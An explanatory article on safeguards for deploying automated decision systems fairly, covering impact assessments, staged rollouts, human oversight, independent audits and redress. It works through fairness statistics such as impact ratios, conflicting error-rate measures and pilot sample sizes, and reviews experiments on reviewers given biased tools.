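# Fair deployment of AI: staged rollout, impact assessment, independent audits and redress

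## What the safeguards are and where they came from

Fair deployment of AI means using automated systems in decisions about people under procedures meant to prevent unfair treatment and repair it where it happens. These systems rank job applicants, score loan requests, pick benefit claims for investigation and help hospitals choose which patients get extra care. Some use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past cases, but many of the best-documented ones use fixed rules or ordinary statistical formulas. A developer builds the system, and a deployer, typically an employer, a bank or a public agency, uses it. Most proposals combine five safeguards: impact assessment, staged rollout, human oversight, independent audit and redress. Advocates prefer these safeguards to declarations of principle because they are procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda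 for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) argues that procurement rules, sector-specific safeguards and remedies might win the public's trust, but that abstract statements of fairness will not.

### One rejected application

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, has planned warehouse shifts for most of her working life, apart from three years when she looked after her father. She applies for a planning job at a logistics company, which uses a screening tool it bought to compare each CV with those of people the company has hired. Few of those people had a career gap, so the tool takes points off for hers, and she gets a rejection email within the hour. This is an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, ends or worsens a person's access to something. The gap is poor evidence of whether she can plan shifts, and in this invented labour market more women than men have one.

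An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm, how badly, and what the deployer will do about it. If the company had written one before signing the contract, somebody would have had to ask the developer what the tool scores, and a careful reader would probably have questioned a penalty for career gaps. Removing the penalty or buying a different tool would have cost little at that point. But an assessment covers only the harms its writers can foresee and the features the developer is willing to disclose, and at that stage nobody has figures on how the tool treats the company's own applicants.

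A staged rollout produces those figures. It introduces the system in steps, with a decision after each on whether to continue. In an offline test, the company runs the tool on last year's applications. In a shadow run, the tool scores live applications, but recruiters decide as before without seeing the scores. A limited pilot then lets the tool affect real applicants, perhaps at a single depot, and full use comes last. Joan's problem would probably have surfaced in the shadow run, when recruiters invited women whom the tool had ranked near the bottom.

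Later stages of a rollout can contradict the results of earlier ones. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city reported in its public register entry that its bias analysis had found more equal treatment than under the existing method on almost every sensitive characteristic. It then ran a live pilot and found that the system was still not fair and effective, according to reporting carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Applicants also keep changing after a rollout ends. And even when a company runs the rollout of a hiring system well, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

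Human oversight means that a person reviews the system's output at each decision and has the authority to overrule it. Joan's covering letter explains the gap, so a recruiter who opened her file could put her through. A recruiter without that authority, or without time to open the file, just passes on the score. Even a diligent reviewer sees applications one at a time, and couldn't tell from any single file if the tool advanced half the men but only two-fifths of the women.

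In an independent audit, someone outside the organisation looks for such patterns, either because the developer or deployer commissioned the audit or because the law requires it. An auditor might take a year of the company's records and compare how often men and women advanced, or submit pairs of CVs that match in everything except a three-year gap. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call the access needed for the second test "black-box" access, where the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the workings. They argue that auditors should get at least this much, since it exposes no trade secrets and works both before and after deployment. They acknowledge that it cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In an outside audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine a system without being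 hired by the developer or deployer, often with less access. Either kind of audit might expose the penalty for career gaps, but it would not get Joan an interview.

Redress means putting right a wrong decision through explanation, correction, reversal or compensation. It starts after the decision, usually with the person affected. Joan asks why the company turned her down, learns that the gap was the reason, and has a recruiter look again or, if someone else already has the job, claims compensation. She can do this only if she knows that a tool scored her. Her complaint also fixes only her own case, and unless someone at the company traces the problem back to the tool, the next applicant with a gap will be rejected too.

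### What "unfair" can mean

Joan's grievance is about individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the usual formal version, which is that any two people's outcomes must differ no more than the people themselves do. It is hard to measure how much people differ. Somebody has to decide whether a three-year gap makes two planners dissimilar, and most of the disagreement is over that decision. Regulators and auditors therefore tend to use group fairness, which compares statistics across groups such as men and women.

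The simplest statistic is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so for women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

That figure is exactly at the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, adopted the guidelines with other federal agencies in 1978. In the codified text, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally does not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. Selecting 40 women out of 100 therefore does not fall below the threshold, but selecting 39 would,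 at 0.78.

Falling below the threshold is not yet a finding of discrimination. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure by validating it, or showing that it predicts or represents job performance. The employer should also look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact. Under the "bottom line" provision, the agencies will usually not examine the separate parts of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. This matters a good deal for screening software, because a tool could reject women at a much higher rate than men at the first step and escape attention if interviewers made up the difference later. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed how existing duties under Title VII, the job discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to selection tools that use AI.

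A fixed threshold also does not account for group size. If ten men and ten women apply and five men and three women advance, the ratio is 0.6, far below the threshold. Yet a process that gave all twenty the same 40% chance would produce a gap of two or more people about half the time. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, although chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The guidelines let the agencies discount large differences based on small numbers and act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant. Ferrara finds the same two errors in fairness testing generally, false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

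The four-fifths rule has recently lost much of its official standing in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with Title VII, and the federal personnel office dropped its references to them from 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reported. The EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote on 8 December was two to one, and practices with a disparate impact can still lead to liability under Title VII, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted in the National Law Review. Auditors working under New York City's hiring law still report impact ratios, and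 much of the research still uses 0.8 as its benchmark.

Selection rates don't measure whether the system was right. To measure that, we have to count correct and incorrect results for each group. The table below gives invented figures for a city whose model flags benefit claims for investigation. The city later learns which claims warranted investigation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rightly | 24 | 12 |
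| Flagged wrongly | 6 | 8 |
| Left alone rightly | 54 | 72 |
| Left alone wrongly | 16 | 8 |
| All claimants | 100 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 6 of 60 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False positive share | 6 of 100 = 6% | 8 of 100 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | 6 of 30 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be flagged. It is an honest claimant's risk of being flagged, which here is the same in both groups. The false positive share divides the same wrong flags by everyone in the group, so it measures how much needless investigation the group as a whole bears. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. An investigator opening a file would want to know this rate, which is twice as high for group B. Published accounts do not always distinguish these measures. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that investigated Amsterdam's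 model, defines false positives as a share of people, which is closest to the false positive share. A reader who mistook its figure for a false positive rate would understate the risk to honest claimants.

The model in the table is equally good at its job in both groups, in the sense that it catches 60% of the claims that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. The false discovery rates differ because the base rates do: 40 claims in group A deserved investigation and only 20 in group B. Write *p* for the base rate, *t* for the share of deserving cases the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

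false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the group with the lower *p* always has a higher false discovery rate, unless the model makes no wrong flags or no right ones. Suppose the city cut group B's wrong flags from eight to three and still caught the same twelve claims. The false discovery rates would now match at 20%, but honest claimants in group A would have a 10% risk of being wrongly flagged, against less than 4% in group B. Ferrara credits the general proof to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, who proved it independently during a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A deployer whose groups differ in base rate has to choose which inequality to accept, and an auditor has to say which one the audit measured.

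A model can also treat groups unequally and still produce equal results. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. Joan's employer could reach an impact ratio of 1.0 that way and still reject her for the gap. Impact ratios also cannot measure some harms. The Federation of American Scientists includes harms from systems that work as intended but serve an illegitimate purpose, and from systems that make working life worse, such as software that intensifies the surveillance of staff.

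### Where the proposals came from

All of the safeguards began in other fields. Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to publish the result. Independent audits are modeled on those in finance. Cen and Alur note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made financial audits a common check on fraud, and that a public board oversees the auditors. Staged rollout resembles the phases of a clinical trial, in which a drug goes first to a few volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then to a large group whose results researchers compare with those of people who did not receive it. AI developers and auditors have adopted these practices only in part. Financial auditors follow settled accounting standards, but standards bodies are still developing the measures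 for AI audits, and many software pilots have no comparison group.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published the fullest application of the environmental model to automated decisions, a proposal for public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that, before committing itself, an agency would publish its definition of an automated decision system, disclose each system it had or planned to acquire, assess that system for inaccuracy and bias, and plan access for outside researchers. The public would then comment, and people affected could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The duty would apply however the agency obtained the system, because purchasing rules alone had missed some. The company Palantir, for example, had given its analysis platform to the New Orleans police free of charge,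 which made it less visible to the city council.

This impact assessment was broader than the written analysis that now goes by the same name, because it included an audit and a route to redress. Reisman and colleagues contrasted it with the data protection assessments of European law, which organisations need not share with the public and which give outside researchers no role. It covered only public agencies, however, so it would not have helped Joan. Reisman and colleagues also wrote that environmental impact statements, the precedent for their proposal, had by no means solved environmental degradation, though they were credited with making agencies more alert to it and informing the public.

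Outside auditors usually examine a system after launch, when changing it is expensive. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, instead proposes a five-stage audit by the developer's own staff. Auditors define the scope of the audit and the harms to look for, map the people involved, collect the documents on data and model, test the system, and then consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable and what needs fixing. Each stage leaves a written record. The framework borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where engineers list the ways a part could fail before they build it. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders can't. But the company they are examining pays their salaries, which is the main reason for wanting an independent audit as well.

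Legislators began adopting these ideas in 2019. That year Canada began requiring its federal agencies to carry out impact assessments. These were much slimmer than the 2018 proposal, and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes their style as a checklist. Also in 2019, members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have put a similar duty on large companies. They reintroduced it in later sessions, but it did not pass. New York City enacted its audit law for hiring tools in 2021, the European Union followed with assessment duties in its AI Act, and Colorado and California have written rules on automated decisions. Most of these laws include only one or two of the safeguards.

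### How anyone could know whether they work

Showing that a safeguard works requires knowing what would have happened without it. Controlled experiments come closest, because researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the safeguard, so any difference in results must come from the safeguard or from chance. But these experiments are less realistic, since participants are often volunteers judging made-up cases, without waiting clients or a manager tracking their output. Theory gives cleaner results but is even further from practice. A proof like the one about base rates holds wherever its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether a given agency meets them.

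Observed rollouts involve real decisions and real staff, but they seldom have a comparison group. Deployers also have good reason not to publish pilots that went badly, so the published ones are unrepresentative. Studies of documents, such as completed impact assessments, show what organisations were willing to put in writing, which may differ greatly from what they did. Compliance studies count how many organisations carried out a legal duty, but a missing audit report is hard to interpret because the company may have broken the law or concluded that the law did not apply to it.

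Outside audits can show that a particular system treated groups differently at a particular time. Auditors choose systems they already suspect, so the share of audited systems with faults can't be used to estimate the share among all systems. Surveys and interviews cover things that records leave out, such as whether a recruiter feels free to overrule a score, but their accuracy depends on who answers and how well people know their own habits.

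Complaint records have a similar gap. The share of appeals that succeed can't be taken as the share of all adverse decisions that were wrong, because people who appeal differ from those who never learned they could. Compensation cases offer the most detail, often because a court or public inquiry had the power to demand documents, but they cover only the disasters that came to light. Many involve fixed rules or crude data matching, so their lessons apply only partly to machine learning. People need notice and a way to appeal whatever the software, but an error that a lawyer could find by reading a rule may take statistical testing to find in a model.

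## What theory says about when these safeguards can work

### Why go slowly

Advocates of staged rollout argue that harm caught early reaches fewer people, and that a system is easier to withdraw before an organisation depends on it. The first claim holds when a fault takes a certain amount of time to discover, but not when it takes a certain number of decisions. Suppose a screening tool handles 1,000 applications a week in full use and 100 a week in a pilot, and wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. If complaints take 13 weeks to reach someone who can act on them, the tool will have wrongly rejected 260 people in full use but only 26 in the pilot. Now suppose that nobody complains, and the company can spot the fault only by comparing 2,000 decisions. The pilot takes 20 weeks to produce that many and full use takes two, but 40 people are wrongly rejected either way.

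Economists have built this distinction into models of how fast a society should adopt a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that information about the risk of disaster arrives over time, however little anyone uses the technology. Every month without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. In their model, waiting is worthwhile only because users might be unable to switch back. The adoption rule multiplies the expected loss by the chance of this happening, so if that chance is zero, the best policy is to adopt the technology as soon as it outperforms the old one. They also find that unregulated firms may adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

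*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only in use, and sooner when use is wider. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and damage of 3 per period if the technology turns out to be harmful, and that a second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below one in three. A planner who learns by adopting, and can withdraw, should adopt fully at any chance up to about 49%, because the first period shows whether to stop. (The 49% is calculated from the model's payoff equation because the threshold printed in the January 2024 draft has a sign error.) If withdrawal is impossible, the planner should be more cautious, starting at about 59% of full scale when the chance of harm is 30%.

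Real deployers learn both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits* and study a regulator who knows less than the firm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on growth in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately learns. A rollout with a decision after each stage works roughly this way. But their proof assumes that scale can never be reduced, which is the assumption most favourable to caution.

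So the argument for going slowly depends on how hard it is to go back. A company can easily cancel its subscription to a hiring tool, but doing without the tool is hard if the company has already let go the recruiters who used to read applications. Change is easiest at the start, when there is least evidence about what to change. Withdrawing the system also does not undo what it has already done, so Joan's job would still have gone to someone else.

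*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company's own returns and finds that a pilot is the best choice only if the capability it creates is worth more than its cost and the value lost by not deploying fully. A flexible system that can absorb later improvements justifies earlier deployment. The model counts harm to applicants only when it costs the company money, so a company following it would pilot less than the public might want.

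Some harms don't appear in a small trial, however long it runs. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that several experts favoured releasing powerful models in stages, but others warned that some risks emerge only at larger scale or with more diverse users, and that stages which miss a major risk create false assurance. The warning applies to decision systems too. If one logistics company's tool penalises career gaps, an applicant can try another company, unless every company in the region has bought the same tool. A pilot at a single depot would not reveal that problem.

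### How large a trial must be

Whether a pilot can detect unequal treatment depends mainly on how many people pass through it. Suppose a tool truly selects 50% of men and 40% of women, exactly the gap at the four-fifths threshold. In a group of *n* people, the observed selection rate varies by chance around the true rate *r* with variance *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*. The observed gap between two groups of *n* therefore has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

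√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / *n*] = √(0.49 / *n*)

By convention, statisticians call a gap real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. To clear the bar in 80% of trials, the usual target for statistical power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.49/*n*) and solving gives

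*n* = 2.80² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385

The company needs about 385 men and 385 women. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the general formula for groups of unequal size. If the lower-rate group makes up a share *s* of all applicants, the total is

*N* = 2.80² × [0.25/(1 − *s*) + 0.24/*s*] / 0.10²

When the smaller group is a tenth of applicants, the total comes to about 2,100, including about 210 from that group. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 210. An auditor who submits invented CVs can avoid this problem by sending equal numbers for each group, but the mix in a pilot depends on who applies.

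Few pilots are that large. A pilot with 100 men and 100 women would detect the ten-point gap only about 30% of the time, and could reliably detect only gaps of about twenty points or more. Halving the gap, to 50% against 45%, raises the number of people needed to about 1,560 per group. A small pilot therefore cannot show that the tool treats men and women alike, though it can show that the software crashes, that it rejects everybody from one postcode or that recruiters misread the scores.

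Error rates are harder still to measure, because each one is calculated from only part of the group. If a quarter of claimants in each group deserve investigation, comparing the share of them that the model misses takes four times as many claimants as comparing selection rates of the same size. In hiring, a larger pilot would not help, because the company never learns whether the people it rejected would have done well.

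Dividing people into subgroups shrinks the samples further. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, divided patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a subgroup can be too small to give conclusive evidence, however large the disparity. For example, a tool that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a subgroup by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6%, so even four rejections out of four would not meet the 5% standard. Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, because an auditor who runs twenty tests at the 5% standard on a fair tool should expect one false alarm.

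When a sample is too small, the result of a fairness test depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. A standard test presumes that the system is fair, and a small sample rarely overturns that presumption. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Singh and colleagues note that an organisation auditing itself might prefer to presume unfairness and try to disprove it. The system would then nearly always fail a small trial. Readers therefore learn very little from a pilot report that finds "no significant difference" among 200 applicants, unless it also gives the smallest gap the pilot could have detected.

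The shadow run avoids part of this problem. Since the scores affect nobody, the company can run the tool on every application at every depot until it has the 2,100 it needs, and the delay harms no applicant. A shadow run can't show what recruiters will do once they see the scores, so a small pilot is better used to test that.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

With enough data, an auditor still has to decide which rates to compare. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the relation behind the earlier benefit-claims example in a form that isolates the false positive rate:

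FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is again the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share missed among people who should be flagged.

The formula only counts people. Out of a whole group, the system rightly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR). Each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or two wrong for every three right if PPV is 0.6. Multiplying the two gives wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − *p* turns that into a share of the people who should not be flagged. Here is the result for two groups of 300 with base rates of 50% and 25%, when both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.2:

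| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged rightly | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 80 | 40 |
| Should not be flagged | 150 | 225 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 150 = 53% | 40 of 225 = 18% |

A flagged claimant is equally likely to be dishonest in either group, and the system misses the same share of dishonest claimants in both. Yet an honest claimant in the first group is three times as likely to be flagged. If each investigation delays payment by six weeks, honest claimants wait an average of 3.2 weeks in the first group and 1.1 in the second.

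The dispute over COMPAS followed this pattern. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova found both statements correct. In the records from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal FNR would be enough to make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. However, the base rates include only recorded offences, so if police catch more of one group's offences, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing.

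Many summaries overstate the proof, which shows only that if base rates differ, PPV, FPR and FNR cannot all be equal across groups unless the system makes no wrong flags or no right ones. A system can still equalise two of the three, and one measure can improve without another getting worse. If PPV rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the table's two groups while FNR stays at 0.2, the false positive rates fall to about 9% and 3%. Fewer honest people then come under suspicion in either group, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from 36 percentage points to 6.

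Elzayn and Goldin (2026) generalize this point in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They consider scores that are accurate on average, so that, for example, 30% of all the people with a score of 30% have the predicted outcome. For such scores, a weighted sum of the unfairness on three common measures equals the score's average squared error multiplied by a figure for how unevenly the outcome falls across groups. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 25%, that figure is 0.27. The total unfairness is then 0.053 for a score with a squared error of 0.20, and half as much for one with a squared error of 0.10. Adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged only move unfairness from one measure to another, and adjustments that reduce accuracy add to the total. However, unfairness to one group on one measure can cancel unfairness to the other group on another measure,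 so a small total does not prove that nobody is treated unfairly.

Exact equality may also be unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed a gap of up to five points on each measure and found many combinations of error rates that met all three conditions, even where base rates differed by as much as 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that would satisfy the conditions. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one at every selection size. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, they found none. Their search used records in which the outcomes were already known, so a deployer would still have to train a model that finds a fair selection without knowing them. The system in the table, with its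 gap of 36 points, would fail even with a five-point tolerance.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates stay fixed. If people adjust their behaviour to the rule, as taxpayers might when they learn what triggers an inspection, then some rule can equalise error rates and the reliability of flags across groups, even when the groups' circumstances differ a good deal. This might help a tax office, but it is little use to a hospital because patients don't choose whether they are ill.

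Most deployers still have to choose a fairness measure, as the designers of the Amsterdam system did, and the choice depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are investigated or refused, as in Amsterdam, the figure to compare is the false positive rate or share, which measures how many people are harmed without cause. If they receive extra care or tutoring, the harm falls on those the system misses, so the figure to compare is the false negative rate. An impact assessment can record this choice before anyone has seen the results, which matters because a deployer who has seen them can usually find some measure on which the system looks fair.

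### Who pays the auditor, and what a breach costs

Auditors also need an incentive to be thorough. Cen and Alur describe the usual arrangement, in which the organisation hires an outside auditor under a contract that sets the scope of the work. An auditor who tests only what the client suggests will probably keep the contract next year, but may lose it by reporting bad news. The client can also shop around for a lenient firm. Concern for their reputation can push auditors to be thorough, but only if somebody later checks the audit and publishes the findings. The obvious remedy is to have a third party choose and pay the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. Researchers tested this approach on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

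The audited firm faces a calculation of its own. If it cares only about money, it will comply with a duty when

*q* × *F* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that a breach comes to light and leads to a penalty, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying. Say an audit and the changes it leads to would cost $40,000, the penalty is $100,000, and one breach in ten comes to light. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the firm saves $30,000 by doing nothing. To change its mind, the regulator would have to catch more than four breaches in ten or set the penalty above $400,000. New York's hiring law, with its cap of $1,500 per violation, can deter only if the city finds violations often and counts many of them.

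Complying with an audit requirement costs more for a firm whose tool is unfair. Every firm pays the auditor's fee, but a firm with a fair tool gets a good result to publish, while a firm with an unfair one must also pay to fix it and gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. When enforcement is weak, the firms with the worst systems are therefore the first to skip the audit, and the published audits will make the market look fairer than it is. Penalizing firms that have no audit also does nothing about poorly done audits, which are much harder for a regulator to spot than missing ones.

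The condition shows where the other safeguards help. For example, a duty to tell applicants that a tool scored them raises *q*, since people who don't know about the tool can't complain about it. But the condition leaves out much of why firms obey or break the law. Many obey a law because it is the law or because a large customer insists, and others break it because they have never heard of it.

Lawsuits can raise both *q* and *F*. In a separate model, Gans finds that liability after the fact does better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. That advantage depends on injured people being able to win. In a US disparate impact case over hiring, the claimant first shows that a practice harms one group more, and the employer then shows that the practice serves a real business need. The claimant must then prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory practice that worked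 about as well. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that, for a screening model, this seems to mean building a rival model, and claimants seldom have the computing power, the data or access to the original. They propose a less demanding method, which is to train as few as seven small models and extrapolate from them whether a fairer large one exists. Their experiments used only synthetic data, and a claimant would still need a sample of the training data from the other side. Until courts accept this kind of evidence, the threat of a lawsuit will deter less than the wording of the law suggests.

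### What an audit covers and how long it lasts

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can report only on what the organisation lets them examine. Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access, and add that its results are easy to attribute to the system. If two CVs differ only in a career gap and get different scores, the system is responsible. Hiring records are harder to interpret because they also reflect who applied and what the recruiters did. But an auditor with access only to the tool cannot see the employer's cut-off score, which selection rates depend on. The auditor may also need the training data to explain a disparity, and the developer's internal documents to learn whether it considered alternatives.

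Black-box testing is also limited by what the auditor thinks to test. Twenty yes-or-no features of a CV make over a million combinations, and free text or video makes far more, so auditors test the features they already suspect. They would find Joan's penalty only if someone thought to test career gaps. If a firm knows the test in advance, its system may also look better in the test than in use.

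Even a thorough audit describes a system only as it was on a particular date. Many organisations now build their tools on a language model that another company runs, and that company can change or retire the model when it likes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly such changes make audit findings out of date. The study asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. It repeated the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 queries in all.

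All the models favoured founders from elite universities each time, which Facchini does not claim is unfair, but the size and form of that preference changed. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Its overall pattern of preferences had changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest test. The withdrawn model, from DeepSeek, had funded elite founders slightly more often than others and given them much more money. Its successor funded them far more often, with a gap of 33 percentage points instead of 7, but gave those it funded only a little more money. An auditor who checked only the amounts,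 where the first audit had found most of the bias, would have missed most of the successor's bias.

New York's law lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year, but Facchini found no provider that promised a year's notice before changing a model. The stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider had promised six months and given three. Facchini therefore proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, even if the last one is less than a year old, and that every response should carry a record of the model version that produced it. An organisation that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers does not have this problem.

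Small employers are in a worse position. A company with 100 applicants a month, a tenth of them from the lower-rate group, would take 21 months to collect the 2,100 applicants needed to detect a ten-point gap, and the model behind its tool may well change before then. It therefore cannot audit its own outcomes in time and has to rely on tests with invented applicants or on records pooled from many employers.

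Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit can certify an unjust policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the system's goal. This objection applies even to an audit with full access and fresh data. Their example is a formula that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The formula predicted what patients would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, Black patients were sicker than others with the same score. Predicting need more directly would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only how well the formula predicted costs could have passed it. Similarly, a model that flags benefit claimants with equal error rates across groups might serve a policy so punitive that no agency should automate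 it, and the audit would lend that policy some authority.

Ragnedda and Ruiu respond by proposing a wider audit. Auditors would also ask who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. The proposal would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, and give affected communities a say in the system's goal before it is deployed.

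This answers the objection when the choice is hidden. The developer used cost as a stand-in for need, and an auditor who asked why could have found the fault with ordinary statistics. It works less well when people openly disagree about the goal. Whether a city should investigate claimants aggressively is a political question on which an auditor has no special authority, and a client is unlikely to pay someone to tell it to abandon the project. An auditor can report what the goal is, who chose it and who is harmed by the errors. Rejecting the goal is up to those with power over the deployer, such as a council, a court or the voters, and they can do so only if the audit reaches them.

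## Controlled experiments on oversight, auditors and deployment

Human oversight protects people only if reviewers notice and overrule bad advice, and independent audits do so only if auditors report the evidence accurately. Researchers can test whether this happens by randomly assigning who gets a biased tool or which firms may choose their own auditor. Several public agencies have also let researchers randomise whether staff saw a live system's score in each case.

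### Reviewers with biased advice

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the first experiments of this kind in 2019. They recruited members of the public online to estimate how likely defendants were to offend or miss court before trial, and showed some participants a risk score. Those who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone. Seeing it also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. However, the participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was detained.

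The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited professionals instead. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and had decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Participants earned more if an applicant they had picked did well.

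A third of the participants had no help. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The bias was easy to see because the researchers told participants that relying on the generic tool could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

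The warning did not keep the bias out of the decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, reports that participants followed the generic tool as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided without a tool tended to favour women. The fair tool removed that preference, while the generic tool led participants to favour men. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair tool did not eliminate bias by nationality.

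Yet the participants often overruled the tool. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by consistently following either tool. Reviewers can therefore overrule a tool often and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate is not proof of good oversight. An employer would learn more by comparing the selection rates of men and women with and without the tool.

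Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with or without a tool. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them described their role as representing the employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to overrule the tool. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides, give reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and test both the software and the final decisions for bias.

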